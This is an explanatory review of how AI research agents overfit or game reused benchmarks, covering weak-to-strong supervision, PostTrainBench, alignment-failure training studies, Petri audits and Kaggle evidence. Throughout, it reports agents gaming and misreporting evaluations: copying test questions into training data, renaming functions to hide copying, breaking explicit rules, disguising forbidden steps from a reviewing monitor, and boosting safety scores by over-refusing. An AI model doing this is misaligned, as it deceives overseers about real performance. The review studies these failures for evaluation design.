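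In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward. Similarly, if a developer trains a research agent by rewarding high scores and leaves the notes on the planted behaviours on the same computer, the agent may learn to look for the notes. Adding testbeds wouldn't help, because their notes would be on the computer too.

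### Fresh testbeds from the same source

The bounds compare an agent's score on the suite with its expected score on fresh testbeds from the same source. They assume the testbeds are independent random draws from that source, but AuditBench's designers chose its 14 behaviours deliberately, and program-generated testbeds may be too similar to count as independent.

Even if the draws were random, the theory would not cover testbeds built another way. Suppose AuditBench's designers made 5,000 more models, each trained on documents about the fictional PRISM-4 to have a different behaviour. An agent that had learned to start every audit with text completion would probably do very well on them. If its developer had followed the rules for one-bit feedback, the bound would correctly place the agent's true success rate within 5 points of its score. But that rate would apply only to models trained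 on such documents, and the agent could still fail on most models trained on example conversations instead.

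## What shortcuts have research agents found?

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues let nine research agents make unlimited scored attempts at a problem, and the agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving it. In *PostTrainBench*, some agents broke explicit rules against cheating. Neither study involved planted properties.

### Learning from a weak teacher

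The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model on labels from a less capable one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems much smarter than they are. The weaker model, called the teacher, was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The teacher gets some of the labels wrong, and a good method lets the student learn from them without copying the mistakes.

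The researchers built three datasets, each of which asks for a choice between two options. In the chat dataset, the model judges which of two answers is better. In the maths and coding datasets, it judges whether a proposed solution is correct. The score is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

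Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% closes three-quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR on the chat dataset was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague suggestion about where to start, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The agents shared their findings and code. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

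The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially made the test set a validation set, the data developers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scores on the same test, and some of it may be luck.

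### Four kinds of shortcut

The researchers had tried to make the datasets hard to cheat on. They kept the correct labels off the agents' computers. In the coding dataset, they included as many correct programs as incorrect ones at every level of difficulty, so that agents couldn't use difficulty to guess which programs were correct. They also collected the programs from many language models, so that no single model's style would dominate.

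The agents found patterns in the data anyway. On the maths dataset, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student always to choose that answer. The coding dataset used programs from many models as a precaution, but this let an agent group the programs by the model that had written them and work out which groups were more often correct.

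A second kind of shortcut relied on chance. Training a model involves random choices determined by a number called the seed, and some seeds happen to give better scores than others. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

Agents also used the scores they got back to work out the correct labels of some test examples.

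On the coding dataset, agents wrote and ran tests for the programs, which gave them the answers without using the teacher or the student. This would be good practice in ordinary software work, but the experiment was meant to represent problems where nobody can easily check the answer, so the method would be no use there. PGR doesn't detect this shortcut because it measures only how often the answers are right.

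Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that used such hacks. That protects the headline result only to the extent that people recognised the hacks, and the researchers had predicted none of these four. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

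Wen and colleagues also checked whether the agents' methods became more complicated as their scores rose, which is a common warning sign of overfitting. The methods grew more complex at first, but their complexity then levelled off while the scores kept climbing. This is only mildly reassuring, because a check on complexity would miss shortcuts as simple as "choose the most common answer".

### Why a second test didn't catch them

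Each dataset came with two test sets. One resembled the training data, and the other was out-of-distribution, meaning it came from different material. For coding, the training problems were easy to medium and the second test used harder problems from the same collection. For maths, the second test used problems from the AIME, an American competition. A method that had only learned quirks of the training data should do well on the first test and badly on the second.

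On maths and coding, the methods that exploited patterns in the data passed both tests. This is probably the experiment's most important result for anyone designing a suite. The second test changed the difficulty or source of the problems but kept the structure that the shortcuts relied on.

A simplified version of the coding dataset shows how this can happen. Suppose two models each wrote half of the programs, and 75% of the first model's programs are correct but only 25% of the second's. An agent could be right 75% of the time by recognising each model's style and marking all of the first model's programs correct and all of the second's incorrect. On an out-of-distribution test with harder problems, the figures might be 70% and 30%, and the agent would still pass with 70% accuracy without having learned anything about whether a program works.

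A suite of planted behaviours has the same weakness if its designers plant them all by one method, because an agent that has learned to spot traces of that method could also pass a test on new behaviours.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. But a new dataset can still share the structure that a shortcut relies on. Running the programs, for example, would work on almost any coding dataset. Designers need some idea of what a shortcut is before they can choose a test that breaks it, and in this experiment they didn't foresee any of the shortcuts. This is a good reason to read the agents' methods as well as score them. Anthropic calls for both evaluations that agents can't tamper with and human inspection of the agents' results and methods.

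### New datasets and a larger model

The researchers let the agents hill-climb on the chat dataset because it was the hardest to hack, and kept the maths and coding datasets to test whether the resulting methods worked elsewhere. They then applied two leading methods from the chat dataset to maths and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to add or remove any part of a method.

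| Method | PGR on maths | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another leading method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The best method's success on the chat test clearly wasn't just luck, because even its weaker result, on coding, was about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method failed on coding because it relied heavily on the student's own judgements before training, which are much less accurate for code than for maths. Nobody had cheated, but the method needed those judgements to be accurate enough, as they were for chat and maths, and nobody could have seen this from the chat scores.

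A further test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method tested asks the untrained student, in several ways, which of two answers is better. It uses the replies to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and trains the student on corrected labels. Its gain of 0.5 points on a dataset of preferences about helpful answers was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues' fuller account, it had reached 0.78 on the chat dataset, well short of 0.97.

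This one failure doesn't show whether the method was fitted too closely to small models or was a good method that the researchers set up badly, since either would have produced the same result. The model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly. They asked only for a one-letter choice between A and B, and hadn't tried letting the model reason first.

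### Training on the test

*PostTrainBench*, which appeared in March 2026, gives agents a more routine job, which is to train a base model to do as well as possible on a named benchmark. A base model has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours on one graphics processor, and it can search the web and choose its own data and training method. There are 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover maths, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

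The rules forbid the agent from training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the scoring code or starting from any other model. After each run, a judge, also a language-model agent, reads the code and looks for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models. If it finds either, the run gets the score of the untrained model.

In the original results, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Part of the agents' gain required little research. Untrained models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples alone raised their average to 18.1%.

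The judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, and eight of those 12 involved HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Opus 4.6 had only 12 runs on HumanEval, so if each flag marks a separate run, two-thirds of those runs were flagged. The researchers argue that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to cheat, but their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags. The judge can also miss contamination or flag runs that had none.

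Some agents blatantly copied benchmark questions into their training data. MiniMax M2.5 included all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 included HumanEval problems and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to see.

Other cases were closer to ordinary research. Opus 4.6 looked at which questions its model got wrong on a tool-use benchmark and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria of HealthBench, a benchmark of health advice, and wrote training data to suit them. These methods resemble the legitimate practice of studying a model's errors on a practice set, but they are a problem here because the agents used information from the test itself.

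An agent can also contaminate its data by mistake, which can inflate the score as much as deliberate copying does. The tool-use benchmark's files are labeled "train" online but contain the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval. Software that searches for matching text may not catch this kind of contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that such software can miss paraphrased test questions.

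Agents can also lose track of a rule they understood earlier. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training attempts, it used them anyway. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

These rates are for models from early 2026 and may be out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

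Giving a flagged run the untrained model's score removes the benefit of cheating, but developers then can't tell from a low average whether an agent is bad at training models or is good at it and was caught cheating several times. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a later benchmark for training multimodal models, resets scores in a similar way but keeps more detailed records. Its audits record separately what material an agent could have reached, what it accessed, and whether there is evidence that it used the material in a forbidden way.

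Scores have risen quickly since March. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 39.0% on the original 28 tasks for a system in which several agents divide the planning, coding and analysis. It reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's standard coding tool. The official models still score higher, at 51.1%.

A revised version of PostTrainBench drops the tool-use benchmark. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for Qwen3-4B, one of the base models. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 53.7%, against 61.2% for the official version of Qwen3-4B. It beats the official version on writing, health advice and programming, but scores only 25% on competition maths, against 53%. These comparisons favour the agents, because they train a separate model for each benchmark, while the official version is a single model that has to handle all of them.

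### Overfitting without breaking a rule

An agent could follow every rule in PostTrainBench and still overfit. The rules let it score its model on the benchmark as often as time allows, and the judge's instructions permit it to read the test questions as long as it doesn't train on them. If it tries ten training recipes and submits the one with the highest score, that score will probably be a little too high, but a judge reading the code would find no violation. Testing the model on new questions would reveal the inflation, but not whether it came from choosing the best of several recipes or from training on copied questions.

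*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much honest search inflates a score when agents have little opportunity to cheat. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours turning Qwen3-4B-Base into a single general-purpose model. They could test it on a development suite of six tasks whenever they liked and see every scored answer, and they requested 255 full evaluations. They couldn't alter the scorer, and the system filtered benchmark questions out of any dataset they brought in. The researchers also kept a second suite that the agents didn't know about, with a counterpart for each development task, such as programming problems from 2025 instead of 2024.

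| Model | Development suite | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before training | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507) | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' model scores 67.3 on the development suite and 48.2 on the hidden suite. The hidden suite is harder, and the official model's score falls by about as much, so the drop is not a sign of overfitting. The agents' model leads the official one by 0.8 points on the development suite and by 0.3 on the hidden suite, and that half-point difference is well within the noise. If the agents had overfitted badly, most of their gains would have disappeared on the hidden suite and left their model far behind.

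The agents noticed the effect of luck themselves. From the second day, they retested 23 of their best candidates, and 19 had first scored higher than their retest average. Across all 23, the first score was too high by 0.4 points on average and by 1.1 at most. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported the average of several evaluations of the final model instead of its best score.

However, the hidden suite is not completely independent of the development suite. Each includes one task from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, though the types of chore differ. The agents trained their model on ALFWorld examples, and it beat the official model on this task by 13.8 points on the development suite and 7.9 on the hidden one. Averaged over the other five tasks, it trailed the official model by 1.8 and 1.2 points. The skill carried over to new types of chore, so this isn't a trick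 like recognising a program's author. But both suites use the same simulator, so neither tests how well the model would handle a different one.

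## Does scoring on several benchmarks at once prevent overfitting?

A trick that raises the score on one benchmark often does nothing on another, so scoring every attempt on several benchmarks should make tricks less rewarding. Chen and colleagues built their study of ten alignment failures around this idea. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 trained a small language model to reduce one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

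These failures occurred naturally, rather than being planted, in publicly available models with two to seven billion parameters. There was therefore no answer key, and the scores are only as informative as the benchmarks. The agents didn't change during the study, so it provides evidence about overfitted methods, not overfitted agents.

### Combining the scores

For each failure, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks, some of which were separate parts of one published benchmark. The evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement, or headroom, a method achieved on each:

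headroom closed = (trained model's score − original model's score) / (perfect score − original model's score)

If the original model scored 40% and the trained model scores 70%, the method has closed half of the headroom.

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 90%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is ∛(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1), or about 42%. A method that closes 60% on each gets 60% either way. A method that closes none of the headroom on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

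However, several narrow fixes can produce as high a geometric mean as one general fix. If the agent repairing the Corvex model had to improve scores on kettles, toasters and vacuum cleaners, it could teach the model never to name a brand of those three products. The agent would get a perfect score, but the model would still recommend Corvex blenders.

The winning method for deception shows how a suite can shape a fix. All three scored benchmarks were parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The method used separate training examples for questions asked under pressure, passages to continue and false premises, so its design seems to follow MASK's parts. But it also guarded against a crude fix by pairing prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model couldn't succeed by contradicting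 everything it was told.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted and received a separate score for each after every attempt, but they couldn't read the test questions. Repeated scores can leak information about a test even when its questions stay secret, so Chen and colleagues' claim that an agent "never sees benchmark test examples, so it cannot overfit a benchmark" is too strong. The benchmarks are also public, so Claude may have learned during training what their questions look like.

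### Results on the hidden benchmarks

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents. It had to test the same underlying problem with different material. This table gives each winning method's overall score on the benchmarks the agents optimised and describes the hidden benchmark.

| Failure | Headroom closed | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
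| Deception | 82% | A new dataset with different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in other material) | 79% | A new dataset in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar type of jailbreak and a different grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another part of a benchmark the agents optimised |
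| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark the agents optimised |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking whether summaries match their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset in which users push back repeatedly |

The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods had no real effect and each was as likely to do worse as better, this would happen about one time in 1,000. Chen and colleagues also applied their chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains held up. This is good evidence that the agents found more than quirks of the scored benchmarks. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and some hidden benchmarks were closely related to the scored ones.

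Picking winners from roughly 150 attempts probably inflates the headroom figures. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, so luck could plausibly add around 10 points. That would be a small part of the 82% for deception but could be a large part of the 26% for sycophancy. This bias doesn't affect the result on the ten hidden benchmarks, because the researchers picked the top method without using them.

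For the tests on larger models, however, the researchers chose whichever of several leading methods scored best on the hidden benchmark. They then used the same benchmark to measure the gains on larger models, so those gains may be slightly inflated too.

Cheating is unlikely to explain the main results. A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged suspicious ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor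 caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, and spent up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their work. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. An agent in that position could read the result and try again, so the comparison is much stronger evidence for the value of feedback than for agents being better researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

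### What the capability checks missed

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, school-level maths and instruction following. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass.

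All ten winning methods scored lower on following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The method that closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking also lost 10 points in maths. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in instruction following across all ten methods is unlikely to be chance. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the same paper, describes the methods in its abstract as "preserving general capability". The version with the more cautious title has "largely preserving", which fits the data better.

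### Optimising a single benchmark

To test whether the combined score made methods generalise, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with only one scored benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. They then ran the team's winning method on the whole suite.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (the only one scored) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
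| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent (the hidden benchmark) | 69.4% |

On the extraction part of Tensor Trust, the trained model did worse than the original. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the surface features of one benchmark. The team that had to improve all three scored benchmarks reached a geometric mean of 79%, so it was possible to do well on the others.

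But the method did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it had optimised, a result the researchers don't discuss. A tester who relied on InjecAgent alone would have concluded that the method generalised well. The two scores may be close because Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in material that the model is processing, while Tensor Trust uses attacks that players wrote for an online game. A single hidden benchmark can fail to reveal severe overfitting if it resembles the scored one.

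In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on its team's benchmark for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. On three other scores that a team hadn't optimised, its winning method's average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

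That average is a little hard to interpret, because one of the three scores measures how often the model answers harmless questions. A method could make the model resist more jailbreaks but refuse more harmless requests, and the two changes would cancel out. But two of the three scores fell for each team, so every team had at least one jailbreak score fall. Real improvement on a team's own benchmark didn't reliably carry over to the other two.

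These experiments give good reason to use more than one benchmark. They don't show how many are enough, because they tested only a single benchmark against a full suite, with nothing in between. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible, since they found it hard to predict which single benchmark would lead to a general fix.

### Testing with Petri

The study's most independent test of the finished methods was Petri, an open-source tool that audits a model through simulated conversations. A researcher gives an auditor model a short instruction, called a seed, describing the situation to create. The auditor plays the user, invents any documents or tool outputs it needs, and talks to the target model over one or more turns. A judge model reads the conversation and scores the target's behaviour.

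Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose current version, *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds. Chen and colleagues wrote their own seed for each failure and told the auditor to invent new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10.

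In the audits, the winning methods made models safer than the untrained versions for almost every failure and conversation length. This is stronger evidence than the hidden benchmarks provide, because the audits share no questions or format with any benchmark and the researchers didn't use the audits to choose the winners.

Petri has its own weaknesses. Its scores depend on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to misbehave, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises reading them mainly as comparisons between models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that one of Petri's scores almost perfectly separated ordinary models from versions with their safety behaviour removed. The difference between those models is large, and Petri may be less reliable for smaller differences.

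Scores also depend on the audit's set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores changed when Petri's auditor was given extra material. With one pair of auditor and target models, a real codebase lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised it from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark alone produced most of the effect of those records. Agreement between the judges was moderate. Chen and colleagues used the same set-up before and after training, so their comparisons are fair, but another set-up might rank the methods differently.

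### Did the highest scores mean the safest models?

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the leaderboard for two of the failures. Each score below averages 100 audits.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

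The middle method was about as safe as the top method. It scored slightly better on deception, though the difference is well within the noise. On prompt injection, its audit score was 5.3 points better than the bottom method's and only 0.4 points worse than the top method's. The worst method on deception made the model more dishonest than it had been before training, even though the method improved the model's scores on every benchmark the agents optimised.

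This looks like overfitting near the top of the leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues offer three explanations and haven't run experiments to distinguish them. One is that the benchmarks can produce only so much general improvement, and gains beyond that point are specific to the benchmarks. If so, a more varied suite should help. Another is that small models can't become much safer with half an hour of training, in which case the same methods should do better with larger models and more computing power.

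The third explanation is that safety improves steadily with the logarithm of the benchmark score. Doubling a low score would then improve safety as much as doubling a higher one, so the curve would look flat near the top even if there were no real limit. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right. Luck in the benchmark scores may also contribute to the flattening.

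A separate experiment gives another reason to doubt small differences in benchmark scores. The researchers repeated two of the runs but allowed only methods that a judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, the new winner closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the original, but it did worse under Petri and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41%, but the new one was far safer under Petri. These are single runs, so the differences could be chance. Still, two methods can get the same score on several benchmarks and behave quite differently in conversation.

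### Refusing more to look safer

A model can avoid helping with harmful requests by refusing every request, including harmless ones. In the jailbreak experiment, agents that optimised only StrongREJECT found methods that closed an average of 95.2% of the headroom but failed a check for excessive refusal. The methods that passed the check closed an average of 43.1%. In the most extreme case among the single-benchmark teams, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

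Adding more safety scores doesn't solve this problem, because a model can improve all of them by refusing more often. Chen and colleagues saw this when they ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. These agents optimised a Petri audit instead of benchmarks. The audit used 548 conversations to score ten kinds of harm, including deception, harassment and emotional reliance.

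The untrained models were already fairly safe in several respects, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero. The researchers changed the formula to

score = (m / 10) × geometric mean of the headroom closed on the m kinds of harm that improved

A method that closes 80% of the headroom on one kind of harm and none on the other nine therefore scores only 8%. The researchers also rejected any trained model that wrote gibberish, showed more signs of detecting that it was in a test, became significantly worse on any kind of harm, or refused harmless requests more often than the original.

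On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6%. A rejected method scored 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten kinds of harm. For harassment and hate, it closed 88.3% of the headroom, compared with 32.5% for the accepted method. But it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, as did every other method that scored above 21.6%. On the larger model, the best accepted method scored 38.7%. The twelve methods that scored higher were all rejected for the same problem, and the top four also made the model significantly worse at maths.

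The check worked, but the agents' search produced winners that barely passed it. The check rejected a model only if the low end of its confidence interval for refusals was above the high end of the original model's. On the smaller of the two models, the winner's low end was exactly at that limit, 1.024 on a scale from 1 to 10. On the larger one, the winner passed by 0.001. Both winners probably refuse slightly more than the original models. These differences are tiny, but they illustrate a general problem. When an agent makes hundreds of attempts, the highest-scoring one that passes a check is likely to only just pass.

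### When the audit becomes the target

Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach on a much more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, which had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a general capabilities index, so the experiment is a small trial of a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods.

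In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but the researchers caution that they measured only ten failures, so the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

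Petri was the held-out test in the main study, but here it supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was optimising, and the researchers report no separate hidden test of safety. The checks for excessive refusal and test awareness used the same audit conversations. Because the auditor writes its own messages, it is harder to fit a method to particular questions, but training data could still suit the kinds of scenario this auditor tends to generate or the answers this judge tends to score highly.

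The researchers chose Sonnet 5's solution because it scored best on this audit, so the comparison with the released model favours it. Anthropic also uses Petri to assess its own models, so the released Opus 4.8 may not be entirely independent of Petri, but its training had many other purposes. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

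A model this capable may also recognise an audit and behave better than usual. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it was to distinguish Petri's audits for reward hacking from real use. The audits scored 4.6% on average, and 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and codebases. The check for test awareness catches a model that shows its suspicion in the conversation, but it could miss one that doesn't.

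A better check would run a different kind of audit on both versions of Opus 4.8, such as the one in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), where the auditor takes over from recordings of real coding sessions instead of inventing a setting. This would help show whether Sonnet 5's solution comes within seven points of Anthropic's full training more generally or only on the test it optimised.

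## Why do some heavily reused benchmarks stay informative?

Machine-learning researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years, with far more attempts than the worst-case bounds allow, and the results have mostly held up on new data. Recent experiments with research agents suggest the same. These findings are the best argument against worrying about a reused suite, but they come from ordinary machine-learning tasks and concern the models and methods that people or agents produce, not agents that have themselves been tuned on a suite.

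### Image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions

Researchers had competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, but accuracy was still 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

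Overfitting was probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy on the new tests. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If later models had gained their lead by adapting to the old test images, that lead should have shrunk on the new ones. The new images seem to have been slightly harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the ImageNet test from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed only in how consistently paid workers had matched each photograph to its label, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest.

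This doesn't completely rule out overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. A harder test also spreads out models that were bunched near a perfect score, and this could hide slight overfitting among the best ones.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison because it normally splits each test set at random into two parts, so neither should be harder than the other. Participants see their scores on the public part while they compete, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, one of which had 35,000 submissions,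 the two scores differed by only about one point even among the top tenth of entries. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of a test makes results more reliable. Their data can't show whether it does, because the Kaggle competitions they studied already had limits. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle restricts how often participants can submit and, to some extent, how precise the published scores are. Research agents often have no such limits.

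### When noise looks like overfitting

Research agents appeared to overfit in earlier work on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions. The agents write many candidate solutions, score them on validation data and submit the highest scorer. Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that choosing the submission by test score instead would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Performance also got worse when the agents searched for longer.

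That gap exaggerates the problem because choosing by test score selects whichever candidate was luckiest on the test. This method would win more medals even if no candidate had overfitted.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated what caused the rest. In the earlier set-up, each agent reported its own score, using its own code and its own split of the data, so a mediocre solution could win because of an easy split or a bug. In one case, an agent stored the correct answers as text while its scoring function expected numbers, and the function returned a perfect score for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would have kept that solution as its best indefinitely.

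AIRA2, an agent built at Meta, uses a stricter procedure. Before the search begins, it divides the labelled data into three parts. The agent trains its models on 80%. A separate program scores every candidate on the same 10% (the search data) and returns only the score, so the agent never sees those labels. The last 10% (the selection data) is held back until the search is over, then used to choose which candidate to submit.

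The researchers ran AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle competitions with and without this procedure and measured its percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human competitors it would have beaten. Without the procedure, performance peaked early and then declined, as in the earlier work. With the procedure, AIRA2 ranked 13.0 points higher after 24 hours and 18.4 points higher after 72 hours, and it was still improving. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points.

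Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the agent had overfitted to the search data. If it had, a final candidate chosen by its score on those data should have performed clearly worse than one chosen on the untouched selection data. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising either way. They conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the data. They add that overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

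The check on the search data is good evidence that hill-climbing on a fixed, hidden test did little harm here. The gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points are harder to interpret, because the procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agent all at once. Some of the improvement may come from preventing bugs or gaming rather than from reducing noise.

Hiding the labels also doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere. The team tried AIRA2 on another set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of those 11. For a test of financial questions, the agent had downloaded the dataset's public repository and built a table of the answers, which gave it a perfect score, compared with the previous record of 0.78. The milder cases included starting from a model already trained for nearly the same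 task.

### Can a fresh agent repeat the result from a short note?

Bertran and colleagues, whose one-bit feedback limits what an agent can learn from a test, suggest that reuse does so little harm because successful machine learning methods are usually easy to describe. A researcher may have looked at hundreds of scores, but the final method comes down to a few familiar choices, such as a type of model, a learning rate and a batch size, and that list is too short to encode the peculiarities of thousands of test examples.

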